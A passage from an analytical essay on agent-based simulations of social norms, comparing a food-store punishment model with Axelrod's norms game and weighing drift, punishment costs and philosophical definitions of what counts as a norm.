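If the figures are variances, the populations clearly differ, but agents within a population are hardly more alike than at the start, when the standard deviation was 0.29. The outcomes would be arbitrary, but it is hard to call a limit shared when agents disagree about it nearly as much as random ones would. If the figures are standard deviations, agents within each population converged well, but the populations' averages lie close together, so the outcomes would be arbitrary only within a narrow band. Under both readings, the competing populations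 converged and resembled one another.

The meaningless dummy stimulus serves as a check. Each agent's sensitivity to it starts as a random draw between −1 and 1, which has a variance of one third. Chance can make agents within a population more alike and populations less alike, but the variance within populations and the variance between them should still add up to about a third, or slightly more once mutations add variation.

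The between-run figures are almost certainly variances, assuming that the researchers calculated every trait's figure in the same way. For the dummy trait, these figures are 0.307 under competition and 0.324 under punishment. As variances, they account for nearly all of the expected variance of one third. If they were standard deviations, the variances would be only about 0.09 and 0.10, and differences within populations would have to contribute more than 0.2. The dummy's within-run figures, 0.097 and 0.052, are too small for that, whether they are variances or standard deviations. The averages of the punishing populations therefore differ substantially, by a typical distance of about 0.19, compared with about 0.04 for the competing ones.

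The same check doesn't show whether the within-run figures are variances or standard deviations. Treating them as variances gives totals of 0.40 and 0.38, and treating them as standard deviations gives 0.32 and 0.33. The second pair is closer to a third, but mutation could explain why the first pair is higher. The share of all variation in eating among the punishing agents that lies between populations is about 33% if the figures are variances and about 87% if they are standard deviations. Calculating the same statistic for the first round would show which they are.

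A high within-run figure could also have a harmless cause, because the amount an agent eats changes with its mood. Two agents with identical traits may therefore eat different amounts in the same round. The inherited bite size, before this adjustment, doesn't change with mood. Its within-run figure is 0.036 under punishment and 0.048 under competition, so by this measure the punishing agents are more alike. Its between-run figure is 0.034 under punishment and 0.019 under competition. This difference is in the expected direction but much smaller than the nineteenfold difference in the amount eaten. It seems that agents with a small inherited bite often eat close to the maximum under competition.

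### Could chance produce the same pattern?

A trait that merely drifts can pass both tests for a norm, as the useless lucky number would. According to *Network connectivity dynamics affect the evolution of culturally transmitted variants* (2019), chance matters more in small populations, and drift can serve as a null model, the pattern to expect from chance alone.

The dummy scores higher than the food limit on the between-run test. Under punishment, its between-run variance is about 97% of its initial value, compared with about 46% for the amount eaten. Someone who looked only at the two kinds of spread would conclude that the punishing populations had strong, arbitrary norms about a meaningless signal.

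The dummy figures also suggest that the surviving populations descended from few ancestors. Accidents alone limit the average life to 100 rounds, so a run lasts at least 20 lifetimes. In a simple model where each generation replaces the last, a population of 100 keeps about 82% of its neutral variation over 20 generations, and a population of 10 keeps about 12%. The surviving populations had lost most of theirs. Either they shrank to a few agents at some point, or the descendants of a few successful agents replaced everyone else. Either way, luck in the early rounds would have had a lasting influence on every trait, including bite size.

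Punishment makes drift stronger because it kills agents and leaves smaller populations. The conditions with and without punishment therefore differ in how strongly chance affects them, as well as in enforcement. Within-run figures for nearly all the mood traits are lower under punishment, in many cases by about half. The fixed-size populations that the researchers proposed for studying noise would also help separate the effects of enforcement and drift.

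The competition condition provides the best reply to the objection. Drift operates there too, because it occurs in every finite population that copies at random, even when selection also operates, as *Unbiased Cultural Transmission in Time-Averaged Archaeological Assemblages* (2012) points out. The dummy varied widely among competing populations, but the amount eaten did not, so selection for larger bites was strong enough to overcome drift when nobody could punish. Something must have opposed that selection for bites to vary under punishment, and punishment is the obvious candidate.

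Chance may also set a population's limit while punishment makes agents respect it, much as the risk of collision keeps drivers on a side of the road that was settled by chance. Thresholds that no agent exceeds can drift, as in the 2023 model, and bites then adjust to the new thresholds.

One of three interventions that would separate this account from drift alone is to switch punishment off in populations that have already settled. Anagnou and Salge include this step in their tests for norms, to see whether the regularity disappears when agents can no longer reward or punish one another. In the food-store model, the agents would probably stay alike but move together to the maximum, so the average matters here rather than the spread. If punishment was holding a population at 0.4, its average should rise towards 1.0. If the average stayed at 0.4, either selection was too weak to move it or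 the agents had evolved to hold back without enforcement, which the researchers believe can happen through mood.

Adding agents that take larger bites can test whether punishment maintains a limit on bite size. A simulation could add three agents that eat 0.7 each to a population of 57 that eat about 0.4 each, with the newcomers otherwise copies of the residents. If bite size were neutral, the newcomers would average 5% of the population over many trials, however long the trials lasted. If punishment maintained the limit, their average share would fall. Counting how often they die out would be misleading, because neutral newcomers also die out in 95% of trials. Adding agents that differ only in their sensitivity to the dummy would give a direct comparison.

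The third intervention is random harm. The program would record the damage agents suffer in each punishing population, then inflict the same amount on randomly chosen agents in a population that can't punish. The populations without punishment would be small and subject to strong drift, but eating less would not protect anyone. If their bites ended up at the maximum size, the varied limits in the punishing populations would have to come from the link between eating and being hurt. If their bites varied as much as those in the punishing populations, small population size alone would explain the varied limits.

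### Are two thousand rounds enough?

The later runs are only a fifth as long as the corrected 2023 runs, in which Anagnou and colleagues saw bites slowly increase. The punishing populations differ widely at round 2,000, but they could therefore still converge in longer runs.

The corrected 2023 runs give another reason for doubt. Average thresholds and sanction strengths tended towards the middle of their range, where mutation would eventually take traits that selection doesn't affect. If the thresholds in every run are moving to the same middle value, the limits that depend on them may also move closer together. The later version has a different food supply and different mutations, so this may not happen there, but finding out would require longer runs.

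A population may also switch norms suddenly. In the model in *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms* (2025), a finite population does so when a cluster of agents happens to coordinate on a better but riskier alternative. Such switches are rare, and a list of the stable points isn't enough to predict where a population with a particular history will end up. If populations in the food-store model made similar switches about once every 10,000 rounds, about 34 of the 187 surviving populations would have switched at least once during their 2,000 rounds. Counting the switches in the existing runs would give a first estimate of how long a limit lasts.

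A defender can reply that no norm lasts forever in a finite population with mutation, as the long runs of Axelrod's game illustrated, and that human norms aren't permanent either. A limit that survives 20 lifetimes has outlasted everyone who was alive when it began. This is a good reply to someone who demands permanence, but a weaker one to the suggestion that the populations are all heading for the same limit, as Axelrod's five runs were heading for the same collapse.

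The simplest test is to run the same populations for longer and track the between-run variance. The limits would be stable for most purposes if the variance remained near 0.038 at 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 rounds, but not if it had halved by 4,000. Inserting deviants would also help, as long as some ate only slightly more than the residents. Agents that take 0.3 more than everyone else may die out quickly while those that take 0.02 more succeed, and these small increases would slowly shift the limits.

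Researchers could also start some populations at a bite of 0.2 and others at 0.8, with thresholds to match, and see whether the gap closes. This would test whether both limits can last, but not whether populations reach both by themselves. Anagnou and Salge exclude regularities that would be stable once imposed on a population but that never arise from similar starting conditions, so this experiment is useful only alongside runs that start at random.

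### Competition with more than one outcome

The researchers describe competition as usually tending to one equilibrium. This holds for the competing food-store populations, but other models of competition have more than one equilibrium.

*Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (2026) models two groups, each with its own norm for deciding who has a good reputation. People help those with good reputations, and groups grow or shrink according to how their members' reputations compare. Typically, either group can take over the whole population, and both outcomes are stable. To win, a group must start above a threshold share of the population. A norm that spreads when the groups are equal in size has a threshold below one half, but it can still lose if its group starts out small enough. Competition between norms can therefore preserve whichever norm was common at the start.

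This doesn't directly contradict the food-store result. People in the reputation model refuse help to those in bad standing, so they can already reward and punish one another, and the groups compete over which standard to apply. In the competition condition, an agent can't respond to any particular agent. Some of the variety also comes from different starting conditions, since two runs of the reputation model that start from the same group sizes will have the same winner unless chance matters near the threshold.

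Price competition is a harder case. Anagnou and Salge discuss a 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues in which learning algorithms repeatedly set prices in a simulated market. The algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to respond to a price cut with a temporary price war. Across 1,000 runs with identical settings, they converged on different prices. Sellers affect one another through their customers, as the agents affect one another through the store, yet the prices they settled on were arbitrary.

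Anagnou and Salge treat the price war as a sanction, which seems right, because it begins when a rival departs from the established price and later ends. But the algorithms had no separate act of punishment and punished by competing harder for a while. Whether agents can punish this way depends on whether they can make the harm they do depend on what a particular rival has done. Two sellers in a market can do this easily, since any price cut hurts the only rival. When dozens of agents share a food store, however, an agent can't tell who took too much, and if it retaliates by eating more, it hurts everyone equally, including those who held back.

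If this is the reason for the difference, competition among very few agents sharing a food store might support several limits without any punishment. Researchers could test this by putting two or three agents at each store and letting each one remember what the others took and adjust its bite accordingly. If some groups settled at 0.3 and others at 0.7, supporting different limits would depend on whether agents can target their responses, which some competitors can do. If every group still ended up at the maximum, that would support the researchers' claim that agents need a direct way to hurt one another.

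The original competition condition also needs a harder test, because its populations all start from random bites between 0 and 1, so some agents with very large bites are present from the first round and multiply. Starting every agent at 0.2, and varying how often and how far mutations move the trait, would show whether restraint can last when greedy agents have to appear by mutation. The way the queue divides food suggests that it can't, because an agent that takes slightly more than the others always gets slightly more food when food is short. When food is plentiful, as it may be in a small population during the rich half of the cycle, larger bites still let an agent copy itself sooner.

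## Why does punishing survive here when it decays in Axelrod's game?

Punishing hurts the punisher in both Axelrod's norms game and the food-store model, and neither model punishes agents who fail to punish. But vengefulness falls in the norms game until players defect freely, while many food-store populations still respect a limit when the run ends. Part of this difference comes from the models' rules, and part probably comes from how long the researchers ran their simulations and what they counted as a norm.

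In the food store, it is mostly the readiness to punish that survives. Acts of punishment became rare after the first rounds in the noise-free runs of 2023. In the later version, punishing continues in some populations, but Anagnou and colleagues plot the energy lost to it only for runs that evolved high punishment, so the curves don't show how often it lasts. The punishment thresholds are better evidence, because their averages have a variance of 0.070 between runs, compared with 0.038 for the amount eaten. If selection had pushed every population towards tolerating everything, the threshold variance would be close to zero, as the variance in bites is when agents only compete.

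### The two games side by side

| Feature | Axelrod's norms game | Food-store models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forbidden act | Defecting, in every run | Taking more than the punisher's own threshold, which evolves |
| Possible punishers | Any of the 19 others who sees the act | The ten agents behind in the queue |
| Loss to punisher and target | 2 and 9 | 1 and 10, in proportion |
| Copying | All players at once, by score relative to the average | One agent at a time, when its energy passes 10 |
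| Chance that a copy's readiness to punish mutates | About 3% | 10% |
| Longest runs | 1,000,000 generations | 5,000 rounds as first published, 10,000 in the corrected reruns |

The first row matters most for what counts as survival. In Axelrod's game, the norm has failed if average vengefulness falls from one half to zero. In the food store, a rise in the average threshold from 0.3 to 0.6 is also a large loss of strictness, but bites grow to match. The population then has a different norm, with a limit of about 0.6. A decay that would count as collapse in Axelrod's game can therefore appear here as variety between runs.

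### What one punishment does to the punisher

A punisher in Axelrod's game loses about 2.2 points for every 10 points of damage it inflicts, while a food-store agent loses 1. This difference is probably not decisive, since Anagnou and colleagues also varied how much punishers lose in the 2023 model and reported similar results, though without figures. How a loss reduces an agent's number of offspring seems to matter more.

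If a generation of the norms game has only one defection and one player punishes it, the defector finishes on −6, the punisher on −3 and the other 18 players on −1. The average is −1.35 and the standard deviation about 1.2, so the punisher is more than one standard deviation below the average. It leaves no copies, like the defector, although punishing lowered its score by only 2 points. If a second player also punishes, the defector finishes on −15, the standard deviation rises to about 3, and each punisher leaves one copy, like the players who did nothing. Lone punishers therefore disappear, which speeds up the decline of punishing once punishers are rare.

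The food store has no such sharp cutoff. In the later version, one punishment uses 0.06 units. With a 1% chance of accidental death per round, a family of agents has to double about every 69 rounds to maintain its numbers, which requires gaining roughly 0.07 units per round. One punishment therefore delays an agent's next copy by less than a round.

The small losses from punishing add up. Other things being equal, an agent that punishes once every five rounds will have about 4% as many descendants after 2,000 rounds as one that never punishes, while an agent that punishes once every fifty rounds will have about 72% as many. So 2,000 rounds is long enough for selection to remove agents that punish often, but not those that rarely do. Agents in the later version also tend to punish less when they are losing energy, which limits their losses from punishing when those losses would do the most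 harm.

### Does a punisher gain by weakening its rivals?

A punisher eats from the same store as its target, so a weaker target might leave more for the punisher. For this to favour punishing, the punisher has to come out ahead of the other agents on average. Say punishing costs c and does damage d in a population of N. The average of the other N − 1 agents drops by d/(N − 1), so the punisher gains on them only if

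d/(N − 1) > c, or N − 1 < d/c

In Axelrod's game d/c is 4.5, so punishing is advantageous in this sense with up to five players, but he used 20. In the food store d/c is 10, so it is advantageous with up to ten agents. The noise-free populations of 2023 reached the thousands, where the gain is negligible. The noisy ones usually had about 20 agents, which is still too many. They also left most of their food uneaten, so weakening a rival freed no food that the others needed.

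The extra food also goes to everyone, whether or not they punished. If a rival dies and leaves 0.2 units per round, the 49 remaining agents share it. This is the public good that Henrich and Boyd describe, which non-punishers can exploit.

Punishers do get this gain in some other models. In *Strict or Graduated Punishment?* (Shimao and Nakamaru, 2013), 2,500 individuals contribute to a common pool and punish those who contribute less than they tolerate. Individuals with low scores are more likely to die. When one dies, one of the eight individuals it was playing with fills its place with a copy of itself, so a punisher has a one-in-eight chance of replacing a victim that dies. Punishment and cooperation both started at zero and evolved over a million generations, even when the program matched opponents at random. As in the food store, being punished lowered an individual's score ten times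 as much as punishing did. But with random opponents, this worked under graduated penalties, which grow with the size of the offence, whereas the food store's penalty is the same for any excess.

Nakamaru and Dieckmann (2011), in *Runaway selection for cooperation and strict-and-severe punishment*, found the opposite for mixed populations. When individuals lived on a grid and interacted only with neighbours, contributions, tolerance thresholds and the severity of punishment drove one another upwards. Nakamaru and Dieckmann proved that severity always falls when individuals meet at random, because the only selection on it then comes from the payoff that punishers lose by punishing. Their equations treat the population as very large, which fits the inequality above.

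The food store looks more like this second case. The program reshuffles the queue every round, and no agent takes the place of the one it punished. Anagnou and colleagues don't compare how many offspring strict and tolerant agents leave, so nobody has shown that punishers benefit in their model. The explanation is an inference from other work, and the arithmetic shows that it applies only to very small populations. It could still matter for short periods, because the punishing populations in the later version stay very small.

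### When everybody complies

Once everyone obeys, being willing to punish doesn't lower anyone's score. In Axelrod's game, vengefulness then drifts up or down until a bold mutant defects and the willingness to punish matters again.

Drift in the food store is lopsided because a threshold can drift without penalty only while it stays above the common bite. If everyone takes 0.3, a mutant with a threshold of 0.2 punishes all ten agents it watches. At a punishment strength of 0.5, this uses 0.5 units of energy per round while the mutant eats only 0.3, so starting from 5 units it runs out in about 24 rounds. Thresholds can therefore drift upward and weaken enforcement without being selected against, and bites can then grow.

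Selection steadily removes punishers, but mutation supplies new strict agents. In the later version, a typical mutation is as large as the whole starting range of the trait. If the program resets mutated thresholds below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1, about three in ten mutations of a threshold of 0.5 end up at 0. An agent with a threshold of 0 punishes everyone it sees eating. With ten targets, it destroys 6 units of energy per round, while the store takes in 10 on average, and it dies within about ten rounds. A few such mutants could keep punishment going, and they would also help explain why so few of the punishing populations survive.

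### How long is a long run?

The main runs of the 2023 model lasted 500 rounds, and an agent with 5 units could go that long without eating, so hardly any agent that avoided punishment can have died.

Births also slow down once food is short. When 3,000 agents share 100 units of food, each gains about 0.023 per round after what it burns, and needs more than 200 rounds to make a copy. Having so few births and deaths probably helps explain why the averages stop moving after about 200 rounds.

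Anagnou and colleagues added accidental deaths to the later version so that evolution would continue once populations were stable, but its runs still last only about 20 lifetimes. Axelrod's original runs replaced the whole population 100 times, and even those turned out to be far too short and misled readers. Vengefulness takes time to fall in the norms game too, and a researcher who stopped that game after 20 generations would often find little boldness and some vengefulness left, which looks like a norm.

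Punishing does not always decay in long runs. It lasted a million generations in Shimao and Nakamaru's simulations, but those had a source of private gain that the food store probably lacks.

### A norm of possession

*Modelling the Emergence of Possession Norms using Memes* (Flentge, Polani and Uthmann, 2001) describes an earlier model with features of both games. It has 400 agents on a grid of 2,500 cells, where sugar grows back by one unit per step. Agents move around, eat sugar, have children and die of hunger or old age. They can carry two memes, which are behaviours that pass from parents to children and between neighbours. An agent with the possession meme marks cells as its own and takes no sugar from cells that others have marked. If it also has the sanction meme, it punishes any agent it sees taking sugar from someone else's cell.

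The forbidden act is fixed, as in Axelrod's game, but the agents live off a shared resource, as in the food store. Flentge and colleagues ran each setting 100 times for 2,000 steps.

Respect for possession often let populations survive when agents burned more than 2 units of sugar per step, because sugar could build up on a cell until its owner came back. Without it, populations survived only at 2 units, the lowest rate tested. But agents that ignored the marks ate more in the short term and had more children. When half the agents started with the possession meme and nobody punished, the meme became established only twice, and populations died out after losing it.

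But when each sanction took 4 units from the offender and cost the punisher nothing, every agent in the surviving populations ended up with the possession meme. The norm was easier to establish when agents could see further, because more of them witnessed each theft. When only half of the norm's followers punished, each sanction had to be about twice as harsh to have the same effect, so the outcome depended on the total punishment.

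The researchers then made punishers give up 4 units to inflict a loss of 12. The sanction meme declined from the start, and once it was rare enough, the possession meme declined too. Flentge and colleagues identify this as second-order free-riding. Punishers shared a landscape with the agents they weakened, but living off a common resource was not enough to sustain punishment. However, punishers gave up more than in Axelrod's game and three times as much as in the food store, so the result doesn't show what would happen at a ratio of one to ten.

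Populations with costly sanctions also survived slightly better when neighbours copied one another regardless of success than when memes passed only from parent to child. The copying seems to have slowed the loss of the sanction meme. Slow turnover in the food store may protect punishers in a similar way, by weakening selection against them.

### Where the content of a norm comes from

In the food store, the early rounds and a strict minority largely decide which limit a population gets. Axelrod's players cannot invent a rule, so he discusses the content of norms separately, after his simulations. He lists eight mechanisms that can support a norm once it is partly established, including metanorms, law and internalization, where breaking the rule feels bad even when it benefits the person. He thinks two of them, dominance and reputation, can also start a norm.

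Dominance works because a few powerful actors can punish enough to establish a rule even if nobody else enforces it. Such rules will tend to suit the powerful, whether they are openly unequal, like the rule that soldiers obey officers, or look fair, like a ban on sleeping under bridges that applies equally to rich and poor. Axelrod argues that the powerful support these norms because they benefit from them.

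This resembles the strict minority in the food store, except that an agent with a low threshold there has no special power and need not benefit from the limit it imposes. The 2023 model could represent dominance by letting sanction strength grow with an agent's energy. High-energy agents would then set the limit, and one could check whether limits became more favourable to them.

When people punish through reputation, the punisher loses nothing. Even if few people keep their promises, anybody would rather deal with someone who does, so people avoid promise-breakers out of self-interest. Refusing the deal punishes the promise-breaker without creating a burden that others could shirk.

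Axelrod argues that a norm can also grow out of a signal, so that an "is" becomes an "ought". His example is an accent that suggests good breeding. People treat speakers with the accent better, so others adopt it. If 5 people in 100 have the accent, lacking it reveals little about a person, but if 95 have it, the other five stand out, and people may start to despise them.

Axelrod distinguishes cooperative acts, such as queuing, from conventions with no direct payoff, such as men wearing ties. Failing to cooperate harms others, while a convention becomes a norm only because the behaviour has come to signal something. Ties are his closest example of an arbitrary norm, since another garment could have carried the same signal, but his simulations contain nothing like them. A limit on bites falls somewhere between the two, because the amount affects everyone's food even if several amounts would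 work.

### Making the comparison fair

The simplest step is to run both games for the same length of time. A million rounds of the later food-store version would be about 10,000 lifetimes, which is practical because its populations are small. Researchers should also swap the ratios of the punisher's loss to the target's loss, running the food store at 2 to 9 and at 4 to 12, and the norms game and the possession model at 1 to 10.

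Giving every agent the same threshold of 0.4 and letting only the probability of punishing evolve would test whether variation in thresholds hides a decline in the willingness to punish. This would apply Axelrod's question to the food store simulation. If the probability fell towards zero and bites rose to the maximum, it would mean that the limits in the published runs survived because thresholds could change or because the runs were short. Turning off mutation in the punishing traits after the first few hundred rounds would show how much of the remaining punishment comes from new mutants.

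To test for private gain, researchers could hold populations at 8, 20 and 100 agents and count the offspring of strict and tolerant agents that are otherwise identical. If the inequality holds, strict agents should do better only in the smallest group. Researchers could then give every agent its own ration, so that weakening a rival frees no food, to separate the benefit of extra food from the benefit of having fewer competitors' offspring.

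## Which of these regularities count as norms?

Suppose everyone in a population takes about 0.4 units of food and punishes anyone who takes much more. Some researchers would call this limit a norm and others wouldn't, even if they agreed on every fact about the agents. People who study animals or simulations want a definition they can apply by observing behavior. People who study human norms often want to explain why a rule feels binding, which requires knowing what goes on in people's minds.

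### Definitions based on behaviour

Axelrod noted that social scientists had defined norms by people's expectations, values or behaviour. Definitions based on expectations or values are convenient for interviewers, because asking people what they believe is easier than systematically observing what they do. Axelrod defined norms by behaviour because it matters most for many purposes.

Axelrod's definition makes a norm a matter of degree, so it can grow or decay. A rule that 90% of people follow and enforce against half the offenders they see is more of a norm than one that 60% follow and enforce against one offender in ten. He gave no formula for combining the two figures, so a rule that 60% follow and always enforce is harder to rank. Duelling is his example of a norm that decayed. Before the 1804 duel in which Aaron Burr killed him, Alexander Hamilton wrote down five reasons for refusing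 to fight, including his family, his debts and his objection to bloodshed. He fought anyway because he thought that refusing would end his usefulness in public life.

A very strong norm is hard to fit under this definition, because if nobody breaks the rule, nobody punishes anyone. Westra and Andrews (2022), in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, handle such cases by asking what others would do if somebody broke the rule. They use the term "normative regularity" for what the working definition calls a norm.

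Westra and Andrews chose this definition because they would rather identify a pattern first and then find out what produces it. Psychologists of norms tend to start instead from a mental capacity that they believe produces norms, which Westra and Andrews call "ought-thought", and count a pattern as a norm only if that capacity drives it. But these psychologists disagree about what the capacity is. Some think it consists in representing rules, others in wanting to follow rules for their own sake, and others in beliefs about what people expect, a particular kind of feeling, or shared goals. When chimpanzees step in to prevent an infanticide, each theory requires different evidence that a norm was involved, so the disagreement can't be settled.

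Westra, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2024), in *In search of animal normativity*, suggest two ways to detect social maintenance in animals. Researchers can watch how bystanders treat those who conform and those who don't, or check whether animals conform less when nobody is watching. In one experiment, low-ranking chimpanzees kept trading a token for a carrot, as their dominant female did, even though they preferred grapes and could have traded a different kind of token for one. If they chose grapes in private, social pressure would explain why they chose carrots in front of the group.

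Axelrod's players would pass both tests, since they punish defectors and defect only when they are unlikely to be seen. Agents in the 2023 food-store model would pass only the first, because they punish big eaters but each takes the same size bite however many agents are behind it in the queue. Punishment in that model changes which agents survive but not how any individual agent behaves. Westra and colleagues accept either kind of evidence, so the limit on bites still counts as a norm.

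### The condition that the outcome could have been different

Anagnou and colleagues (2023) adopted Westra and Andrews's definition but also required outcomes to differ between runs, to make sure that the environment hadn't dictated them. Their paper *Normative Feeling* makes this a third condition, after regularity and social maintenance. The behaviour must be one of several equilibria possible in the same environment.

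They were worried that maximal greed would count as a norm. An agent that holds back loses out to greedier agents, and one could say that the others are implicitly punishing it for not being competitive enough, which would make maximal greed socially maintained. They make a similar point about predators and prey, which drive each other towards the fastest possible speed. The several-equilibria condition excludes both cases, because every population reaches the same outcome. They call these processes social scaffolding, by analogy with environmental scaffolding.

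Westra and Andrews had used the term environmental scaffolding differently. Their example is a ski resort that forbids skiing out of bounds. The marked runs lead to the chairlift and the car park, while leaving them risks injury or a long walk, so most skiers would comply without knowing the rule. Westra and Andrews still count it as a norm, because other people scold skiers who break it. The terrain and the ski patrol both help keep skiers in bounds. On the stricter definition, the rule would not count as a norm if every resort with similar slopes ended up with it, however harshly the patrol enforced it.

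We may not need a special condition to exclude competition. Social maintenance requires that others respond to conformity or deviation, and competing agents in the food store don't respond to what any particular agent took. Westra and colleagues point out that a solitary animal would still walk to the only water in a dry landscape. Likewise, a solitary agent at a full store would copy itself sooner by taking the largest possible bite, so maximal greed seems more like walking to the waterhole than following a norm.

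However, Westra and Andrews interpret social maintenance loosely when they discuss Mormon crickets. When the crickets run short of protein and salt, millions of them march in bands up to 10 kilometres long, each chasing the cricket in front to eat it and fleeing the one behind. Westra and Andrews accept this as a normative regularity. But crickets that eat a straggler are eating what they can reach, not responding to a breach. The straggler suffers, much as an agent with a small bite does, because others are feeding themselves. If the crickets qualify, it is difficult to exclude maximal greed without something like the several-equilibria condition.

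Anagnou and colleagues define punishment as harm that an agent inflicts because another has violated an explicit criterion. A simpler remedy would be to require that social maintenance also involve a response to a criterion, whether a penalty or a reward. This would exclude both the crickets and the greedy agents without comparing populations.

### Expectations, rules and conventions

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines social norms through beliefs. In Westra and Andrews's summary, people take a rule to be a social norm when others in their reference network follow it and also believe that people ought to follow it. A person's reference network is the group whose views matter to them in a particular decision. Its members may live far away, so emigrants may keep to the norms of their home country because they still care what people there think. On this view, carrying an umbrella in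 the rain is a custom rather than a social norm, because people do it whatever anyone else does or thinks. Kelly and Davis (2017), in *Social Norms and Human Normative Psychology*, describe Bicchieri's approach as an account of self-fulfilling social expectations. People conform because they expect others to conform and to want the same from them, and their conforming confirms the expectation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the psychology of norms, by Kelly, Setman and Westra, starts from a group's rules about what is allowed, required or forbidden, and treats regularities and sanctions only as typical signs of them. In Sripada and Stich's model, which the entry gives as an example of how this might work, one mental mechanism learns rules from other people's behaviour. Another stores the rules, recognises when they apply, and motivates the person to comply and to punish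 those who don't. People then follow rules as ends in themselves, which would explain why a norm can influence them where no official enforces it. The entry leaves open whether rules are always stored in people's minds, and mentions Westra and Andrews's suggestion that some norms merely emerge from repeated interaction.

Other researchers look for punishment by uninvolved third parties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Normativity* (2026) reports that some treat it as essential to norms, and others as the only adequate evidence of them. An animal that retaliates may just dislike what happened to it, whereas a bystander that punishes without having lost anything seems to object to the breach itself. The food store simulation has no such bystanders, because every punisher eats from the store that the offender depleted. Each punisher also applies its own threshold, which could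 as easily represent a preference as a shared standard.

Powell (2023), in *Social norms and superorganisms*, defines norms by their function, so agents don't need any particular psychology to have them. On this account, normative systems are power structures that regulate behaviour and settle conflicts between levels of selection in favour of the higher level. A limit that stops agents from exhausting their store would qualify, since it favours the population over the individual, and maximal greed wouldn't. The account therefore separates punishment from competition without depending on whether other outcomes were possible. It also seems to exclude rules that harm the group, such as those requiring the wasteful contributions that Abbink's participants enforced, and rules like driving on the right, where nobody's interests conflict.

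Lewis was defining conventions, a narrower idea. David Hume had already observed that languages and money develop by convention without anyone making a promise (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). *Measuring Conventionality* (O'Connor, 2020) lists Lewis's conditions. Members of the group must follow the regularity, expect others to follow it, prefer to follow it if others do, and prefer that each person follow it when the rest do. They must have similar preferences among the possible regularities. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on.

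Lewis also required a proper coordination equilibrium, in which nobody could make anyone better off by switching alone. Driving on the same side of the road meets this condition, because a driver who switches sides helps no one. But when food in the store is short, an agent that eats less than the limit leaves more for the others. The limit on bites would therefore fail Lewis's test even if the agents had beliefs.

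### Six cases

The table applies the definitions to the same six cases. The column for rules uses the Stanford Encyclopedia's definition.

| Case | Axelrod | Westra and Andrews | Anagnou and colleagues | Bicchieri | Rules of a group | Lewis's convention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Animals at the only waterhole | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Maximal greed under competition | No | Probably not | No | No | No | No |
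| A bite size that punishment holds in place | Yes, to a degree | Yes | Yes | No | Doubtful | No |
| Driving on the right | If people punish wrong-side drivers | Yes | Yes | If people think others ought to | Yes | Yes |
| A ban on killing | Yes | Yes | Only if another rule could have emerged | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| A trait fixed by drift | No | No | No | No | No | No |

Everyone agrees that neither the waterhole nor the drifting trait is a norm. Nobody who sees the landscape would mistake the waterhole for a norm, but a drifting trait is harder to recognise, as the dummy stimulus showed.

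Driving on the right is clearly a convention, but whether it is a norm depends on the definition. Axelrod's definition requires punishment, and a collision hurts the driver on the wrong side without the oncoming driver punishing anyone. Driving on the right therefore meets his definition only if people also honk at or fine drivers on the wrong side. Westra and Andrews would count it anyway, since they include keeping to the right on a staircase, which people do because it is easier than pushing against the crowd.

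The ban on killing divides the definitions over arbitrariness, and the evolved bite size divides them over psychology.

### Does a norm have to be arbitrary?

Some norms exist almost everywhere. *Animal Normativity* lists prohibitions of incest and battery as possible universals that may be partly innate. Westra and colleagues think that any basic definition of a social norm should cover bans on theft and violence. If every lasting society ends up forbidding its members to kill one another at will, that ban does not count as a norm under the several-equilibria condition, even though people punish killers more severely than almost anyone else.

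The exceptions to a ban on killing are arbitrary, since they vary between societies. Hamilton's contemporaries condemned murder but expected gentlemen to fight duels, which another society might find shocking. This variation doesn't show that the part of the ban all societies share is arbitrary, and that part most obviously deserves to be called a norm.

A better defence is that other rules were possible but didn't last. Boyd and Richerson's argument implies that severe enough punishment could stabilise almost any rule about killing. Groups with worse rules may have lost to their neighbours or copied them, leaving a uniform record even though there were once several equilibria. That may well have happened, but if it did, researchers can learn little about whether the condition holds by counting societies. They would have to know which rules could have emerged in groups that no longer exist.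 Anagnou and Salge also require the alternatives to arise by themselves, which makes the condition even harder to check.

The one-sided penalties in Yan's model are a cleaner counterexample, because they keep every population at the same behaviour. That behaviour persists only because other people impose the penalties. Westra and Andrews would call it a norm, and presumably so would anyone who lived under it. The stricter definition excludes it because other populations would have ended up with the same rule.

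If a norm must be arbitrary, whether a behaviour counts as one depends on facts outside the community. A simulated population might take bites of 0.4 and punish larger ones. It would have a norm if other runs with the same settings ended at 0.2 and 0.7, but not if they all ended at 0.4, even though its members would treat one another in exactly the same way in both cases. This seems a strong reason to drop arbitrariness from the definition of a norm.

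Arbitrariness isn't sufficient either, because the drifting trait is regular and arbitrary but nobody maintains it. O'Connor argues in *Convention for One Thought* that even a single person can have conventions, which solve coordination problems and could have been different. The philosopher Otto Neurath made a related point about language, that a person stands to their future self as one speaker stands to another. One-person conventions are arbitrary in the right way but involve no community. Requiring social maintenance as well excludes both cases, but the three conditions together may still include the marching crickets, since a band that heads north could presumably have headed south.

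Research on animal culture suggests a better way to handle the arbitrariness condition. Westra and colleagues describe how that field stopped arguing over a single definition and adopted three, each narrower than the last. The broadest covers any behaviour or information acquired socially. The second also requires that the behaviour be typical of a group, persist, and vary between groups in ways that genes and environment don't explain. The narrowest requires that improvements accumulate over generations. Similarly, normative regularities could be the broad category, and researchers could distinguish arbitrary ones as a subset when they need to.

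The parallel isn't exact, because the food-store agents inherit their bite sizes. If this inheritance is genetic, populations with different limits differ genetically, so their limits would not count as culture in the narrower sense. Anagnou and colleagues deliberately allow both genetic and cultural readings because they also want to study how punishment shapes genetic evolution.

### How arbitrary is arbitrary?

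O'Connor thinks that whether something is or isn't a convention is the wrong question. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert had challenged Lewis with a coordination game in which one option's payoff is 100 times the other's. Both options are equilibria, so a group could in principle settle on either. Lewis replied that people wouldn't come to expect one another to choose a much worse option. But as the payoff ratio grows from 1 to 100, there seems to be no particular value at which the choice stops being a convention.

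O'Connor instead measures how hard it is to predict the outcome. If outcome i occurs with probability p<sub>i</sub>, the arbitrariness of the choice in bits is

H = −Σ p<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>i</sub>

This is Shannon entropy, the average amount an observer learns by seeing what happened. It is zero when one outcome is certain, and it grows when there are more outcomes or their chances are more equal.

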